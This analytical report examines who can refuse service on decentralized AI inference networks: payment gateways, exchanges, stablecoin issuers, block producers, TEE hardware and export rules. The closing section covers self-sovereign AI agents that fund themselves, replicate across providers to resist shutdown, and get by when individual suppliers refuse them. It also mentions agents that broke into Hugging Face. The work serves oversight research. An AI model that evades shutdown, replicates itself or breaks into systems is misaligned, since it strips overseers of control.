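Customers can pay Chutes by card without using a blockchain, or in coins without using a bank. Both kinds of payment are credited to the customer's dollar balance on Chutes and are not passed on to miners, who receive newly minted coins instead. A company that blocks a customer's payment therefore doesn't directly reduce any miner's income. On Akash, by contrast, the customer's own deposit pays the machine's owner.

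### The card route and the coin route

Card payments to Chutes go through Stripe, which applies its own terms. Stripe or the card's issuing bank can decline a payment. Stripe could also stop serving Chutes, which would remove this payment option for every customer.

For coins, Chutes gives each account its own deposit address on Bittensor's blockchain. A payment then takes four steps:

1. The customer gets some TAO, Chutes' own coin or another subnet's coin. Many would buy TAO on an exchange, a company that sells coins for ordinary money.
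2. They send the coins to the deposit address.
3. A block producer adds the transfer to the chain.
4. Chutes converts the coins at the market price and adds the dollars to the account, all within minutes.

At $275 per TAO, a deposit of 0.1 TAO would add $27.50, enough to buy about 21 million output text tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash at the August price. A customer therefore needs few successful payments.

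| Who can refuse | What they can see | How precise the refusal is |
|---|---|---|
| Card-issuing bank or Stripe | Name, amount and Chutes as the seller | One cardholder, or (for Stripe) all of Chutes' card customers |
| Exchange | Identity, purchases and the address that receives a withdrawal | One person, whatever the coins are for |
| Stablecoin issuer | Addresses and balances | One address, whoever's money it holds |
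| Block producer | Sender's address, deposit address and amount | One address, but often only a delay |
| Chutes | Account, sender's address and usage | One account |

Only Chutes can tell which model the customer uses. It also records each deposit, including the sender's address and a link to that address's other transactions. A new wallet won't be on any sanctions list, but the blockchain shows where its coins came from. If they came from an exchange, someone with both the exchange's and Chutes's records could connect a Chutes username to a real name.

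Once Chutes has credited a coin deposit, the exchange and the block producers can't take it back. Customers can also transfer part of their balance to another user, so someone refused by every bank and exchange could ask a friend to pay, and only Chutes could stop the transfer.

Gonka's blockchain records only the wallet that funded a broker's session, so block producers cannot single out one of the broker's customers.

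### What an exchange can stop

Large exchanges generally check identity documents before they let someone buy coins, so they can refuse a particular person even if that person creates another wallet. But an exchange can't easily tell whether someone wants TAO to pay for inference or as an investment. It might recognize a withdrawal to Chutes if it knew the company's deposit addresses.

A customer who already holds or earns TAO doesn't need an exchange. Machine owners have a harder time avoiding one. A Chutes miner can swap its coins for TAO on the blockchain, but it needs dollars to pay a hosting company that bills in dollars. If the exchange closed the miner's account, the miner would have to find another buyer for the TAO or a hosting company that accepted coins. An exchange may therefore have more power over the supply of machines than over the customers who use them.

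### Freezing a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two best-known stablecoins (USDT and USDC), can add an address to a block list, which prevents its owner from moving the stablecoins held there. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle's terms reserve this right.

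Both companies used this power after hackers stole billions of dollars from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Circle froze $823 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026). The freezes came within roughly the first hour, according to an analyst quoted in *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026). Seven months earlier, *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) had counted 2,418 blocked USDT addresses and 341 blocked USDC addresses, with about $1.52 billion frozen in total. The Binance freezes came to about 50% more than that. Tether can also destroy frozen coins, and the same study found that it had destroyed $24.8 million of them while recovering funds.

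A stablecoin issuer can freeze an organization's wallets if someone has linked those wallets to the organization. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets connected to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. But *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets frozen after that theft didn't belong to the hackers. If a gateway kept all its customers' deposits in one USDC wallet, a freeze aimed at one customer could lock everyone's deposits.

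Chutes' deposit instructions list only Bittensor coins. A stablecoin issuer could stop a Chutes customer from exchanging its stablecoins for TAO, Bittensor's native coin, but would have no control over the TAO once the exchange was made. TAO doesn't seem to have a block list, though two of Bittensor's three keyholders could presumably add one through a software change.

### Sanctions on software without an operator

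Tornado Cash is the main legal test of whether a government can sanction software that nobody runs. Its programs on Ethereum and other blockchains hide where coins came from. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how they work. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's coin), in a shared pool, together with a scrambled version of a secret. Later the user proves they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one, and the program pays 1 ETH to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money it is.

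In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change its programs. In August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list. It alleged that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion. Six Ethereum users sued, and in August 2023 a federal court ruled for the government.

An appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. The law allowed the government to block property, and the court held that these unchangeable programs weren't property because no one could own them or exclude others from using them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

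The ruling didn't protect the developers from prosecution. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could seek another trial on both. The verdict didn't settle whether a developer violates sanctions by building software that a sanctioned group then uses.

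### How much use fell

Cristodaro and colleagues found that Tornado Cash activity fell by more than 90% within a month on all three blockchains they studied. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, put the decline on Ethereum at 72%. The two figures are compatible because the second compares long-run averages from before and after the sanctions, and the earlier average includes the service's quiet first months.

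Tornado Cash's programs kept working, but its main website went offline. Wallet makers blocked access or displayed warnings, and some companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to handle those from Tornado Cash. People with the technical skill could still use it by typing commands. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ETH, worth $62.6 million, in the first eight weeks of the sanctions. Only 75 of those addresses had used it before, though some of the others may have belonged to existing users.

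Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Censorship*, found no transactions with Blender.io, a Bitcoin mixing service with an operator, after OFAC sanctioned it in May 2022. Tornado Cash stayed available because it had no operator, but most of its users left, and its deposits and withdrawals fell from 16,347 in July 2022 to 1,630 in October.

The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances dropped at first but recovered to around their earlier peaks in most pools. Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals fit Brownworth and colleagues' finding better. Deposits minus withdrawals up to June 2025 come to about 148,000 ETH, roughly a quarter less than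 200,000.

Use didn't recover in the three months that Cristodaro and colleagues could observe after OFAC lifted the sanctions. They caution that they had no similar, unsanctioned service for comparison, so some of the decline might have happened without the sanctions. They also couldn't see where users had gone.

### Block producers and delay

Many Ethereum block producers also stopped handling Tornado Cash transactions, although it was unclear whether the law required this. In the two months to mid-November 2022, according to Wahrstätter and colleagues, at least 46% of blocks came from participants who were filtering out sanctioned transactions. If each block's producer decides independently, the average wait is:

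```
blocks until a transaction goes through = 1 / (1 − share of blocks whose producers refuse it)
```

If 46% of blocks exclude sanctioned transactions, such a transaction waits an average of 1.85 blocks, or about 22 seconds on Ethereum instead of 12. *SoK* (2022), a survey of defenses against people who profit from the order of transactions, reported median waits of 14.9 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.9 for ordinary ones. The refusals caused delays but didn't keep people from using Tornado Cash.

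The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions. Relays are services that pass finished blocks to the computer whose turn it is to add one to the chain. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay had let some of these transactions through, including relays whose operators had promised to block them. Flashbots, the largest relay, took two days to update its list after OFAC sanctioned more addresses in November 2022.

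Filtering became much more common after the government won in court in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that the builders (companies that assemble most blocks) of 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the large builders they tracked, Titan Builder then included nearly all the remaining ones. Titan built 10.6% of blocks, so a user who depended on it alone would have waited a little under two minutes on average. Blocks with these transactions paid lower fees, which suggests that builders didn't include them for the money. The builders who stopped apparently did so because of the August ruling, which an appeals court reversed 15 months later.

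*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) treats censorship on Ethereum as a delay rather than permanent exclusion, but warns that one dominant builder could keep a transaction out of many blocks in a row. It proposes that such a builder lose its entire reward for a block.

Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that a blockchain can't resist censorship by more than half of its validators (here, block producers), who can block a transaction entirely by rejecting any block that contains it. The risk is greater on Bittensor, where only approved computers produce blocks. If 19 out of 20 left out a customer's deposit but accepted the remaining computer's blocks, the deposit would take about four minutes on average. If all 20 refused it, it would never arrive. There seem to be no public measurements of whether Bittensor's block producers filter payments.

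### What carries over to inference

Brownworth and colleagues found that the sanctions on Tornado Cash affected users most, builders less, and the computers that add blocks to the chain little. Sanctions on an inference network would probably follow a similar pattern, and gateways would comply well before distant machine owners. But Tornado Cash users could still reach the service by typing commands when its website disappeared, whereas Chutes' language-model machines accept only calls that Chutes has signed.

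Losing users hurt Tornado Cash more than it would hurt an inference network. Withdrawals are harder to trace when many people use the same pool, so every user who left made the service less private for the others. But when a customer leaves an inference network, that frees up a machine for someone else.

Sanctions could hurt an inference network by lowering the price of its coin. The total value of TORN, Tornado Cash's coin, fell by about 60% within days of OFAC's announcement. The same fall in the price of Chutes' coin would cut the income of the miner in the earlier example from $317 a day to $127, below the $250 a day that the machines cost. Miners might then leave even if the sanctions still allowed them to serve every user.

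Others also have many more chances to refuse service to an inference customer than to a Tornado Cash user. A Tornado Cash user needs a willing block producer only twice, to deposit and to withdraw, while a coding agent that makes 5,000 requests a day needs a willing gateway and a working machine for each one. The agent's owner might need only one successful payment a month, so blocking payments is a slow way to stop a customer who already has a balance.

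The 2024 appeals ruling would also protect very little of an inference network. The court's reasoning depended on nobody being able to own or control the programs in that case. Two keyholders can change Bittensor's software, and Gonka's hosts can change its software by vote. Chutes is a Delaware company, and every GPU that runs a model is a physical object with an owner.

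## Machine owners, sealed hardware and legal orders

The owner of a GPU can always stop serving customers by switching it off. Refusing a particular customer is harder, because the owner has to recognize that customer's requests, which is easier on some networks than on others.

### What a machine owner can refuse

Akash gives machine owners the most control over individual customers. A provider can see the wallet address behind an order and the program the customer wants to run. It can decline to bid on that wallet's orders, or close a lease while the model is running. If it closes the lease, the customer has to load the model again on another machine. Kimi K3 is about 1,400 gigabytes, so transferring it takes around three hours at one gigabit per second.

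A provider that recognizes a customer only by wallet address can't keep them out for long, because the customer can create a new wallet in seconds. But on a machine without a trusted execution environment (TEE), the provider could read prompts in memory and might recognize the customer from those, even under a new address.

A Gonka host can identify the wallet behind a broker's session but not the broker's customer. Hosts can presumably read the prompts, since they check one another's work by rerunning requests. A host could therefore refuse everything from one broker, or drop any prompt that mentions a certain company.

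Gonka's 2025 design does little to discourage selective refusals. By default, a host loses collateral only if it misses more than 5% of its work. If one customer accounted for 1% of a host's requests, the host could refuse all of that customer's requests without a penalty.

One host's refusal would hardly matter if the gateway tried another. If hosts with 20% of the computing power refused a customer, and the gateway tried up to three hosts at random for each request, only 0.8% of the customer's requests would fail. If hosts with 90% of the power refused, about 73% would fail. A boycott by hosts would therefore need very wide support, and every participating host would need a way to recognize the customer.

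Miners on Chutes have less information to act on, because their machines receive calls from Chutes' server and the TEE hides the prompts. A miner who objects to a customer can realistically only take the machine out of the pool, which affects everyone it was serving. No one can stop a miner from leaving, but a miner who leaves gives up future coins.

| Network | What the owner can learn about a customer | The narrowest refusal available to the owner |
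|---|---|---|
| Akash | Wallet, program and, without a TEE, the prompts | One wallet's orders or lease |
| Gonka | The broker's wallet and probably the prompts | One broker, or prompts with certain contents |
| Chutes, with a TEE | Almost nothing | Everyone using the machine |
| Petals | Internet address and possibly the prompts | One internet address |

In Petals, the customer's software connects directly to the volunteers' machines. The volunteer who runs the first layers could work out the prompt, because the model's published weights include the table that turns each text token into numbers.

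### How a TEE and its certificate work

A TEE protects a program from the person who owns the computer. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an owner who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Chutes uses Intel's version, TDX. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have a similar mode that protects computation on the GPU.

The customer also needs to know which program is inside. This is the purpose of attestation, a certificate that the hardware signs. Miller describes the main parties and checks, which fit together roughly like this:

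1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and vouches for it.
2. When the protected program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its code. Changing even one character of the code would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key inside the TEE and gives the public one to the processor.
4. The processor signs a certificate containing the fingerprint and a value that ties the certificate to the public key.
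5. The customer's software checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the certificate is recent. It also compares the fingerprint with the one published for the open-source code.
6. If everything matches, the software encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it.

Inside the TEE, a small program called a proxy decrypts the prompt and passes it to the software that runs the model. The answer goes back encrypted.

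The machine's owner can still see when a request arrives, roughly how long it is and which computer sent it. This reveals little about the customer if the request comes through a gateway, but the owner might recognize the IP address of a customer who connects directly.

The protection also depends on someone checking the certificate. Chutes lets customers download the evidence for each model and says even its own operators can't read prompts in its TEEs. But it offers a 25% discount at a separate web address, where it records prompts and answers for a research project with Harvard. A customer who chose that address would give up this privacy even though the model was running in a TEE.

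Attestation could in principle help with refusals as well as privacy. A company could run its gateway inside a TEE and publish the code, and customers could check that the code contained no list of banned users. If the company later added one, the code's fingerprint would change. Customers could notice this, but they couldn't force the company to keep running the old version.

According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. OpenAI could still close a customer's account, as Chutes can with its encrypted mode.

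### Why a TEE can't keep a machine running

Phala (2026) reported several interruptions on its status page that were unrelated to data theft. It expected one maintenance job to take three of its machines, and every service on them, offline for 30 to 60 minutes. The same three machines had a hardware failure in March. Phala also scheduled maintenance to install a security update for Intel's TEEs and marked the work complete on April 1.

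A network's machine owners still depend on the chip maker. When Intel fixes a flaw, customers may reasonably stop trusting machines that haven't installed the fix, since the certificate shows which security version a machine is running. Intel can also revoke a processor's certificate. The owner could keep the machine running, but customers' software would reject it. Because the certificate doesn't name any customers, revoking it would cut off everyone who used the machine.

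Physical access can defeat the protection, which is a more serious problem for open networks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes an attack that worked against the latest TEEs from all three major chip makers, and notes that these systems are supposed to protect against physical access. An attacker would have to get into a guarded building to reach the machines in an ordinary cloud, but could join an open network as an anonymous owner and attack their own machine.

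After the discovery, Phala promoted Proof-of-Cloud, which verifies where a machine is located. It is meant to "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately". Customers can then be more confident that the machine is in a professional data center and not in an attacker's home.

This makes the network less open to suppliers, because someone has to decide which locations are acceptable. Phala was already selective. When researchers broke SGX, an older Intel TEE, Phala reassured users that arbitrary SGX machines couldn't join and that an approved group held the master key. It presented these restrictions as a security advantage, which they probably were in this case.

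*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that permissionless systems need more than current attestation provides. According to the article, even Google Cloud's attestation didn't include a real endorsement from Google for two common types of TEE, so a certificate could prove that a genuine chip was running certain code without proving that the chip was in Google's building.

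A network meant to have both anonymous machine owners and private prompts must either accept machines anywhere and risk physical attacks, or require known data centers, which are easier for a court to find.

### The November incidents at Phala and NEAR AI

Two companies that sell private inference suffered break-ins in the autumn of 2026. In both cases, the intruders got around the TEE's protection without breaking the hardware.

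According to Miller, intruders entered Phala's systems outside the TEEs and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE protection. Miller believes a properly used TEE would have prevented the theft of prompts. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic. Phala's business suffered most from losing its OpenRouter traffic.

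At NEAR AI, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the TEEs. NEAR AI reported that the intruder could have watched requests on one server on November 8, including requests in confidential mode. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and took data, including chat histories, from 18 older AI agents that were running outside any TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened conversations stored in its Private Chat service or files that users had uploaded to it.

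Miller writes that NEAR AI's TEE "did its job", even though an outsider could read confidential requests. A TEE keeps other software and the machine's owner out of the protected program and certifies which program is running, but it doesn't make that program secure. NEAR AI's own report makes the same distinction.

Publishing the code didn't prevent the break-in either. The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August it noted one of the weaknesses the intruder later used, but it missed the rest. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack by the firm zkSecurity, and none of the providers he knows of pays outside researchers to report flaws in it. Volunteers do most of the checking, and they can easily overlook something.

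Both incidents show how much control the operators still had. Phala's staff could run a server with the protection bypassed. NEAR AI ended every active session, replaced its administrators' credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed new software on all its inference servers. These were sensible responses to a break-in, but the same powers would let NEAR AI shut down a service for any other reason.

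Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier incident, around June 1, in which an attacker used a bug to alter other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved. It therefore had enough control outside the TEEs to restore customers' machines and remove specific users. It could also ban a customer who had attacked no one.

### Whom an order would reach

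Most of the hardware on these networks is probably fairly easy to trace, because the requirements of Gonka and Chutes favor data-center equipment. Public registries show which company controls each block of internet addresses. An investigator with a machine's internet address could usually identify the hosting company without knowing the miner's name, then ask the company who pays for the machine.

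A court could send its order to several parties:

- The gateway can usually identify an account and stop serving it.
- The machine's owner can withdraw the machine, but may not know who uses it.
- The hosting company can disconnect a rented machine, even if its renter objects.

If a court ordered a Chutes miner to stop serving a named person, the miner could comply only by shutting down, and Chutes would then send that person's requests to another machine. An order to Chutes would be more effective and wouldn't interrupt service for anyone else.

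A court order against an Akash provider would be more useful if the court knew the customer's wallet address. The customer could still look for another provider, perhaps in a country where the order had no force. To keep the customer off Akash, the court would have to reach every provider willing to serve them and keep identifying the customer's new wallets.

Shutting down a whole network by ordering owners to disconnect their machines would be difficult if the machines were spread widely enough. Gonka had hosts in more than 26 countries in April, but the number of countries is weak evidence of how many companies control the buildings. If a few international hosting companies housed most of the GPUs, orders to their headquarters might disconnect much of the network despite its geographic spread.

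Authorities may also prefer to pursue the people who build or run a service. In the Tornado Cash case, prosecutors charged the founders, not the owners of the computers that processed its transactions. A machine owner on an inference network has a more direct role, since their hardware produces the answer. They could argue that they didn't know what the answer was or who had asked for it, and a TEE would make that argument more believable.

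### The US rule on remote use of chips

Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has restricted remote use of advanced chips by companies from China and certain other countries. It mainly targets companies that use large amounts of computing power, but it could make anonymous inference harder to offer on a large scale.

Before the rule, a Chinese company could often rent American chips that it couldn't legally import. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls. BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. In its November press release, BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around the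 restrictions.

The rule does this by controlling how the chips are used. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data center abroad can also trigger the requirement if it starts supplying these companies after the chips' original sale. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else is transferring the chips, then has to get a license. BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

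A data center that was already supplying these customers has 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise it could face restrictions on future exports. The requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it probably doesn't cover a chip that has never left the United States.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

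```
TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
```

At Pine's estimate of $40 to $50 a day for an H100, 760 of them would cost $30,000 to $38,000 a day. Of the seven crypto-linked providers in Vantage's August list, only Phala earned that much from all its customers on OpenRouter combined. A programmer in Shanghai using a coding agent would be far below the threshold, and the rule applies to companies anyway.

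But according to Morrison Foerster, BIS applies the threshold to the combined total of "linked data centers", which are facilities connected to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose 100 machine owners each contributed 16 H100s to a pool, and a Chinese AI company used half the pool. Each owner would supply an average of eight GPUs, about 1% of the threshold, but together they would supply 800, which exceeds it.

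It is unclear whether BIS would treat such a pool as linked data centers. Gonka and Chutes both distribute requests across many owners' machines, which is at least similar to balancing work. Akash's providers have a better argument that they are separate, because each one rents out its own machines under its own leases. A single gaming computer at someone's home might not count as a data center. The threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power could still change. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

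According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers later changes in use even when the current owner, such as a secondhand buyer, had no part in the original sale. It also covers US-origin chips built into foreign-made products such as servers, however small a part of the product they are.

The rule could also make it harder to add machines to a pool. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a license. BIS makes an exception for companies with US headquarters or a US parent if someone files the required reports, but an anonymous owner in Singapore wouldn't qualify. The Singapore company in Chutes' proposed federation could have trouble getting new chips there for the same reason, although it might still use machines elsewhere.

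### Whether an anonymous pool could comply

BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. A network where both sides are anonymous isn't set up to do this, and even Chutes may know only a customer's username.

Ignorance gives a machine owner some protection because the license requirement depends on knowledge. But US export regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that something is very likely, and authorities can infer it when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. An owner who supplied a few GPUs to a varied pool would be in a fairly strong position, but an owner would lose that position after hearing that a Chinese lab was using most of the pool and deciding not to ask about it.

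The most practical solution would be for gateways to identify only their largest customers. A gateway could limit each anonymous account to the equivalent of eight H100s and ask for company documents from anyone who wanted more. Ordinary users would not have to identify themselves. A company could try to stay anonymous by splitting its work among 95 accounts, but it would need many separate payment sources and would risk detection when the accounts behaved alike.

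Even this might not be enough if BIS added together the computing power that many smaller Chinese companies used. The gateway would then have to know roughly where all its business customers were based, or keep its total capacity below the threshold. Networks with fewer than 760 H100s or the equivalent are already below it.

On Gonka, brokers would have to do the checking, and hosts could vote to accept only brokers that did. Akash may have no gateway to do it, so a provider with a very large order would have to ask the customer directly. Customers with small orders could probably remain anonymous.

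A foreign data center that ignored the rule would risk export restrictions as well as a fine. BIS warns that it may add people involved in evasion to its Entity List, which would severely restrict their access to American technology. It could also temporarily ban exports to them. A machine owner who expected to buy new Nvidia GPUs every few years would have good reason to comply, even in a country where US courts had no authority.

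Collecting company names and ownership records to comply with the rule would also help a gateway recognize a customer it had banned, at least among its larger customers. The rule itself doesn't require anyone to cut off a named individual.

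## What it would take to cut off one customer

An AI agent with its own wallet and no responsible owner would probably be the hardest customer to cut off. It has no passport for an exchange to check or parent company for a gateway to ask about. If it caused harm, a court might have nobody to fine. But someone would still have to run its model every time it took a step, so people could stop it by cutting off its access to the model, even without knowing who was responsible.

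### What makes an agent self-sovereign

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define such an agent as an AI system that pays for its own operation and acts online without continuing human involvement. They argue that tools for meeting all four of the conditions it must satisfy already exist separately, but they don't think anyone has built a fully self-sovereign agent yet.

| Condition | What already exists | What is still difficult |
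|---|---|---|
| Works without supervision | Agents that finish large projects, such as a 100,000-line compiler, with little guidance | Small errors build up over long jobs |
| Earns and spends its own money | Cryptocurrency wallets, and inference services that accept coins | Few signs of steady profit |
| Survives the loss of a machine | Ordinary tools for renting servers and installing software | The agent needs spare money to pay for copies |
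| Adapts to new conditions | Automated testing and updating of code | Changes can break things that used to work |

An agent that depends on a sponsor stops when the sponsor ends the program or withdraws its keys. If an agent pays its own bills, its hosting company can still stop it by closing its account. Qu and colleagues think an agent becomes hard to shut down only when it can start copies of itself on other companies' machines.

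To pay its own bills, an agent has to satisfy this condition over a day, a week or longer:

```
expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + payment fees + failed attempts
```

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a running cost of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, for agents that use the model MiniMax M2.5. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for all its other costs. If it instead leased a GPU at $2.20 an hour, as in the earlier Akash example, it would lose about $170 a week, so it would have to earn much more to operate without a shared gateway.

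Their main evidence that agents can't yet earn reliably is out of date. They cite a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A high score doesn't guarantee a profit, because the agent's running costs could exceed its fees. Fable 5.2 is also a closed model, so Anthropic could stop an agent that used it by deleting its API key. An agent that used an open-weight model wouldn't depend on Anthropic, but it would probably complete fewer jobs.

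Qu and colleagues expect that the first such agents will share at least part of their income with their developers. Investigators could then follow the money to a person. If an agent and its copies shared one wallet, the developer could also stop them by withdrawing the funds.

An agent can cause serious trouble without being self-sovereign. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that they didn't copy their own weights or try to get replacement computing power. It predicts that self-sovereign agents will eventually appear and that some will be hostile.

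### What Spore.fun still needed from people

Spore.fun is the closest thing to a real test. Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched it on December 25, 2024, as an experiment in which AI agents would fund themselves and produce new agents. Each agent issued a coin on the Solana blockchain, promoted it on the social network X, and used the proceeds to rent computing power in Phala's TEEs. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create "children" with slightly different settings. An agent that didn't reach this target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

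Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the experiment through blockchain records, interviews with two developers and 17,214 posts by the original agent. That agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. At Pine's estimated price for an H100, that would rent one for more than six years if the agent could sell its holdings at the quoted value. Cutting off only its income might therefore have taken years to stop it.

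But people could have stopped it in several other ways, and the experiment needed their help to continue:

- Phala's developers had a kill switch that could end any agent.
- They also rewrote the launch process after traders' bots repeatedly bought up new agents' coins before ordinary buyers could.
- X limited how often the agents could post, required a verified phone number for automated accounts, and could suspend them.
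- Traders supplied the money.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that people who held a parent agent's coins voted on the purpose and characteristics of its children. Strangers on X could also influence the agents. Hu and Rong report that some strangers repeated an insult so often that it entered an agent's memory and the agent began using it.

Phala nevertheless advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong's own accounts also conflict. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, February 2026) states that even the original developers couldn't terminate an agent after deployment, but it doesn't explain what had happened to the kill switch. The 2025 account is probably more reliable for the period it covers, since it draws on interviews with the developers.

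Creating child agents didn't make the agents much harder to stop, because they all ran on Phala's machines and Phala could have shut them all down at once.

### Who is responsible and who can stop it

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that decentralized systems spread responsibility across so many parties that no one ends up responsible. A cable operator isn't responsible for the data it carries. Blockchain computers process transactions regardless of their purpose, and the owner of a machine with a TEE can't see what the program inside is doing. The agent makes the decisions, but nobody can sue it because it isn't a legal person, and everyone else can reasonably say that another party is responsible.

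Three months later, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguished an "accountability gap," where authorities can't find anyone responsible, from an "incapacitation gap," where they find someone but that person can't change or stop the system. The paper's example of the second is Tornado Cash, which kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

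An ownerless agent would clearly create an accountability gap, but Tornado Cash is a poor guide to whether anyone could stop such an agent. Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum's computers, whereas a large language model has to run on particular GPUs outside the blockchain. Whoever controls those GPUs, or the gateways in front of them, can refuse to serve the agent without knowing who owns it or seeing inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

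Hu and Rong also understate what the other parties can do. They write that a blockchain can't discriminate between transactions, but while Tornado Cash was under US sanctions, the companies that assembled most of Ethereum's blocks came to exclude its transactions. They also write that no platform has the power to remove these agents, but Phala, whose machines ran their main example, banned several customers' accounts in June 2026.

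Their argument is stronger when an agent can switch providers. If a conventional cloud company closed its account, the agent might continue on a GPU marketplace, so each refusal would only interrupt it. However, Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent is still vulnerable at every layer. People who wanted to stop it would need every available supplier of just one essential resource to refuse service, rather than having to cut off its internet connection, blockchain access and machines all at once. This is most realistic where there are few suppliers, such as the companies that offer a particular large model.

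### Who could intervene

The table applies the powers described in earlier sections to an ownerless agent. The speeds are rough judgments, except the one for the stablecoin freeze, which is based on the Binance case.

| Who intervenes | Can they identify the agent? | Can they act alone? | How quickly? | Would other customers be spared? | What would the agent have left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
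| Gateway, such as Chutes or a Gonka broker | Its account, but perhaps not the lack of an owner | Yes | Minutes | Yes | Other gateways or a leased machine |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | Its account | Yes | Minutes | Yes | Accounts with individual providers |
| Company that hosts the agent's own program | Its account and server | Yes | Minutes | Usually | Any copy on another company's server |
| Akash provider | Its wallet and program | Only on the provider's own machines | Minutes | Yes | Other providers |
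| Chutes miner | No | Only by withdrawing a machine | Minutes | No | The rest of the pool |
| Gonka's hosts | A listed wallet, but not a broker's customer | No, they have to vote | As long as the vote takes | Not if the agent uses a broker | Other brokers or networks |
| Stablecoin issuer | Its address | Yes | About an hour | Yes, unless the address holds several people's money | Other coins and prepaid balances |
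| Bittensor's block producers | Its address | No, they would all have to refuse | Unclear | Yes | Prepaid balances and other networks |
| Chip maker | No | Yes, by revoking a processor's certificate | Unclear | No | Other machines |
| Court or regulator | Only from other parties' records | No, someone has to carry out the order | Hours to months | Depends on who receives the order | Suppliers the order doesn't reach |

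Gateways, routers and the company that hosts the agent's program are in the best position to intervene, because they can act quickly, on their own and usually without affecting anyone else. Their main difficulty is knowing that there is a reason to intervene, since an ownerless agent might send the same kinds of requests, at the same hours, as an ordinary company's coding agent.

Gateways also need to recognize the agent when it appears under another account. Suppose ten gateways could serve it, and each has a 90% chance of recognizing and refusing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse it is only 35%. Raising each gateway's chance to 99% would raise the combined chance to 90%. Gateways can already close accounts, so better identification and shared evidence would help more than new powers.

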